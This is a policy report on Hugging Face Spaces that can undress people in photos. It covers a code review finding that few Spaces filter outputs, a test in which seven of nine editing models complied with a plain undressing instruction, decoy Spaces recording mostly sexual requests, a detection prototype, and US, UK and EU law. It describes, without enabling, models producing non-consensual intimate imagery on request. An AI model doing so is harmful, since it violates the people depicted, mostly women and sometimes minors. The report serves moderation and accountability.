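On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video for checks on user inputs and on outputs. Only 3 percent showed evidence of an output check, and none checked the input. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so 3 percent is about 15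 Spaces.

Those few mostly used a classifier that comes with Stable Diffusion. The Space generates a picture and passes it to the classifier before the visitor sees it. If the classifier finds it sexually explicit, the visitor gets an error message.

This method can find only safeguards written into a Space's code. It would miss a model trained to refuse, or an outside service that filtered requests. Many of the unfiltered Spaces may also have been unable to make NCII, since the review was not limited to apps that alter photos of people.

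### One instruction to nine models

The researchers tested the nine models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant for image editing. They gave each model an AI-generated photo of a person and the same plain, six-word instruction to undress her. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, so developers can prevent such edits when they control the whole service.

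Hassan and Stan both described this as a test of Spaces or tools, but Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote that they prompted the models. A Space can add a filter that its model lacks, although the code review suggests that few do. The test used nine models and one instruction, so it cannot show how common the capability is across Hugging Face, or whether different wording would have worked on the two models that refused. It does show that a visitor would have needed no skill to find a model that complied.

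### The decoy Spaces

The researchers also wanted to know what people ask image editors to do. No collection of real requests existed, so they put their own decoy image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face and recorded what visitors submitted. The decoys never generated anything and showed every visitor a generic error message. The researchers kept no account names, internet addresses or device details.

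In a week the decoys received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4, a vision-language model, classified 73 percent of them (about 789) as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset of its classifications by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent (about 655) were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the photo, and 95 percent of the people targeted were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7 percent) targeted a minor. The nonsexual requests were for routine edits, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

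Recognizable people appeared in only 3.6 percent of requests, whereas most of the models in the Civitai collection depicted celebrities. This difference fits the idea that editors extend the abuse to people nobody would train a LoRA of. However, the researchers could not tell how many of the unknown faces belonged to real people and how many were AI-generated, so the 655 requests cannot be counted as 655 victims.

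The number of users behind the 655 requests is unknown, because someone who received an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers had no account details to check. They also did not report how many decoys they ran. In a follow-up note, AI Forensics put requests targeting children at up to 4.5 percent of the total, slightly below the 4.9 percent calculated from the original figures.

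Bouchaud and Semenzin called 73 percent a lower bound for Spaces of this kind because they had not advertised the decoys as sexual. That is too confident, since a new and obscure editor might attract an unusually high share of sexual requests. People who want a background removed can use many well-known products, while people whose sexual requests are blocked there have a reason to try an unfamiliar Space. The experiment is strong evidence that many people look for sexual image editing on Hugging Face, but it is a weak basis for estimating what share of all image editing there is sexual.

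### Storing a model and running it

Hugging Face has no part in how people use a LoRA after they download the file, but when they use a Space that runs on its computers, their requests and the resulting pictures pass through those computers. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* says hosts find AI systems hard to govern partly because the systems can both "contain" content and serve as open-ended tools. With a Space of this kind, the host supplies the computing in addition to the content and the tool.

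OctoML was in a similar position in 2023. 404 Media reported that it generated Civitai's images on rented Amazon servers, so it could add a filter. A user on Civitai's Discord server expected the filter to block harmless images too.

Several people usually stand between a model's creation and a finished image, and each controls something different:

| Party | What they control | What they don't control |
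|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The training data and whether the model learns to refuse | Copies that others have downloaded and altered |
| Uploader | The file's name, description and labels, and whether it goes online | What people combine it with |
| Host | Search, removals, account bans and the computers that run Spaces | What people do with a file after downloading it |
| App operator | The choice of model and any checks on requests and results | Other apps that use the same model |
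| User | The photo, the instruction and whether to share the result | The safeguards in an app that someone else runs |

Someone who downloads an editor and runs it at home is both operator and user, and can remove any check in the code. Safeguards in a Space therefore won't stop a determined person with a good graphics card, but they would stop many people who rely on a free web page because they lack the hardware and knowledge to run a model themselves.

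The user who asks for the image is most directly to blame. But users are numerous and usually anonymous, and many operators are hobbyists who may never have thought about abuse. Hugging Face is the only party that can act on all the Spaces at once. Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote that their aim was better moderation, and did not accuse the company of being the source of the tools or the images. One of AI Forensics' lead researchers went further in a comment Hassan quoted, arguing that a lack of "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse the company from responsibility for "predictable outcomes".

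### Whether Hugging Face could filter Spaces

Hugging Face's response to the study is known mainly from Hassan's letter, which cites press coverage. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image editors use safeguards and said it was working on the gap. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

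The argument for this is reasonable. A Space can run any code its creator writes and can receive requests and return results in any format, so Hugging Face can't simply place one filter in front of 1.5 million different programs.

AI Forensics answered with a prototype that tests whether an app can produce NCII at all, without inspecting visitors' requests. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explained in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that looking for nudity is not enough, because people also make sexual images of invented or consenting subjects. Their method uses freely available software to compare the face in the original photo with the face in the result. If the faces are similar enough and a second classifier labels the result sexual, the app can undress the person in a photo.

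A program can do this automatically only if it can operate each Space. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83 percent of the 55 most popular "trending" image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a common framework for AI demos that lets other programs send requests to almost any app built with it. By August 2026, the system had found multiple Spaces that could undress people in images, although the researchers did not publish a count or an error rate. AI Forensics wrote in an update to the project page for its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that deploying such a system would be "a substantial mitigation".

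Hugging Face's reported claim and the prototype's results can both be right, since scanning every request is a different task from testing every app. But a host that can test apps has less need to scan requests. It could test an image editor whenever a creator publishes or changes it, then require an output check on any editor that fails. The shared framework also weakens the claim, because its standard way of passing requests to apps probably gives the host a standard place to filter them, at least for most editors.

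The prototype's makers acknowledged its weaknesses. The similarity threshold is arbitrary. If it is too strict, the system misses apps that slightly alter the face, and if it is too loose, it flags apps that draw someone else. Nudity detectors also miss requests that sexualize a person who stays clothed, and some visitors to the decoys made such requests. An operator could also change an app after it passed, so the host would have to repeat the test.

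The method would not have found the Civitai copies, because a LoRA of a celebrity needs no input photo. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggested adding a celebrity-recognition tool, which would still miss private individuals. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes checking a fine-tuned model's internal numbers for signs of illicit training pictures, without generating any images. The paper leaves the controlled experiments to future work, and many real-person models are trained on ordinary portraits, which such a test would not be designed to flag.

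### A rule about purpose or about capability

GitHub's ban on projects that are designed for making NCII, or that encourage it, is one model for a clearer policy. GitHub considers a project's configuration and marketing, the outside sites it links to, and the kind of support its maintainers provide. Under a similar rule, Hugging Face could remove a Space marketed as an undressing tool, or a LoRA whose page links to the archive's index.

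It would be less useful against a general image editor that has an innocent description but also undresses people on request. The editor's makers may have designed it for retouching holiday photos. To cover such tools, a rule has to consider what they can do and whether anyone has tried to prevent abuse, as the EU's new law does.

### Requests from officials

Hassan, the committee's ranking member, wrote to Delangue on 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its findings. The senator asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make NCII, and how many it had removed. Hassan also asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs and what had prevented it, and asked the company to explain the roles of the host, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service.

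Another question was how people could report that someone had used a tool on Hugging Face to make intimate images of them. A reporting form would help few victims, because someone who finds a fake nude of herself usually cannot tell which tool produced it.

Hassan asked for answers by 20 August. It is unclear whether Hugging Face replied. The letter was only a request and carried far less force than the payment processors' pressure on Civitai.

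*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content. None of the three seems to have announced any action since.

### US and UK law

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required covered platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

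The act covers images, not the tools that make them. If Hugging Face is a covered platform, it would have to take down a sexual sample image from a model's page when the person shown asked. The act does not require it to remove the model or to add a filter to a Space that returns images privately to one visitor.

The United Kingdom has gone further by legislating against the tools themselves, though the legislation was not yet in force when Transformer reported on it in June 2026. How it affects hosts will depend on when it takes effect and whether supplying a tool includes storing one that someone else uploaded.

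### The EU ban

The EU's ban starts on 2 December 2026 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Bouchaud and Semenzin described the measure as still awaiting formal adoption, but the EU had published the final text in its Official Journal on 24 July, four days before their study.

The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material. The same applies if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical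 modification.

Stan argued that the ban would miss the point because the tools are hosted upstream on Hugging Face and need not be apps. But the final text applies to AI systems of any kind, including a free Space that edits photos, whether or not they are marketed as "nudifiers". An unfiltered editor that undresses people when given a plain instruction looks like a clear case of the second kind of violation. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and output filtering among the possible safeguards.

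Stan's objection is stronger on who has to comply. The EU AI Act's *Prohibited AI Practices* chapter defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. For most Spaces, that is the person who built the app. Hugging Face supplies the computers, but it is not obviously the provider of an app that a user created.

Hugging Face may also have duties as a host under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, a host is not liable for illegal material it stores for a user if it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves this rule unchanged. Hugging Face could therefore lose this protection if it received a specific report about an illegal Space and didn't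 act quickly. It is less clear whether running a Space counts as storing it. The company can argue that it executes whatever code users supply, but a regulator can answer that generating an image on request is more than storage.

It is also unclear whether the ban applies to real-person LoRAs, because it covers AI systems and a LoRA does nothing on its own. A regulator might treat a file labelled for pornography of a named actress as part of a prohibited system, since adding the file to a model takes little skill. That argument would be much harder to make about an unlabelled portrait LoRA.

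Many ordinary users fall outside the ban too. It prohibits a "deployer" from using a system to make NCII, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Someone at home who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image would therefore have to be prosecuted under other laws. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize making sexual deepfakes and then making them public, but it may not cover images the maker never shares.

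Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can withdraw unsafe products from the market, Euronews (2026) reported. A fine is a stronger deterrent for a company than for an anonymous hobbyist with a free Space, so enforcement will depend heavily on whether regulators can reach the host. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the European Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices date from February 2025 and do not cover the new bans.
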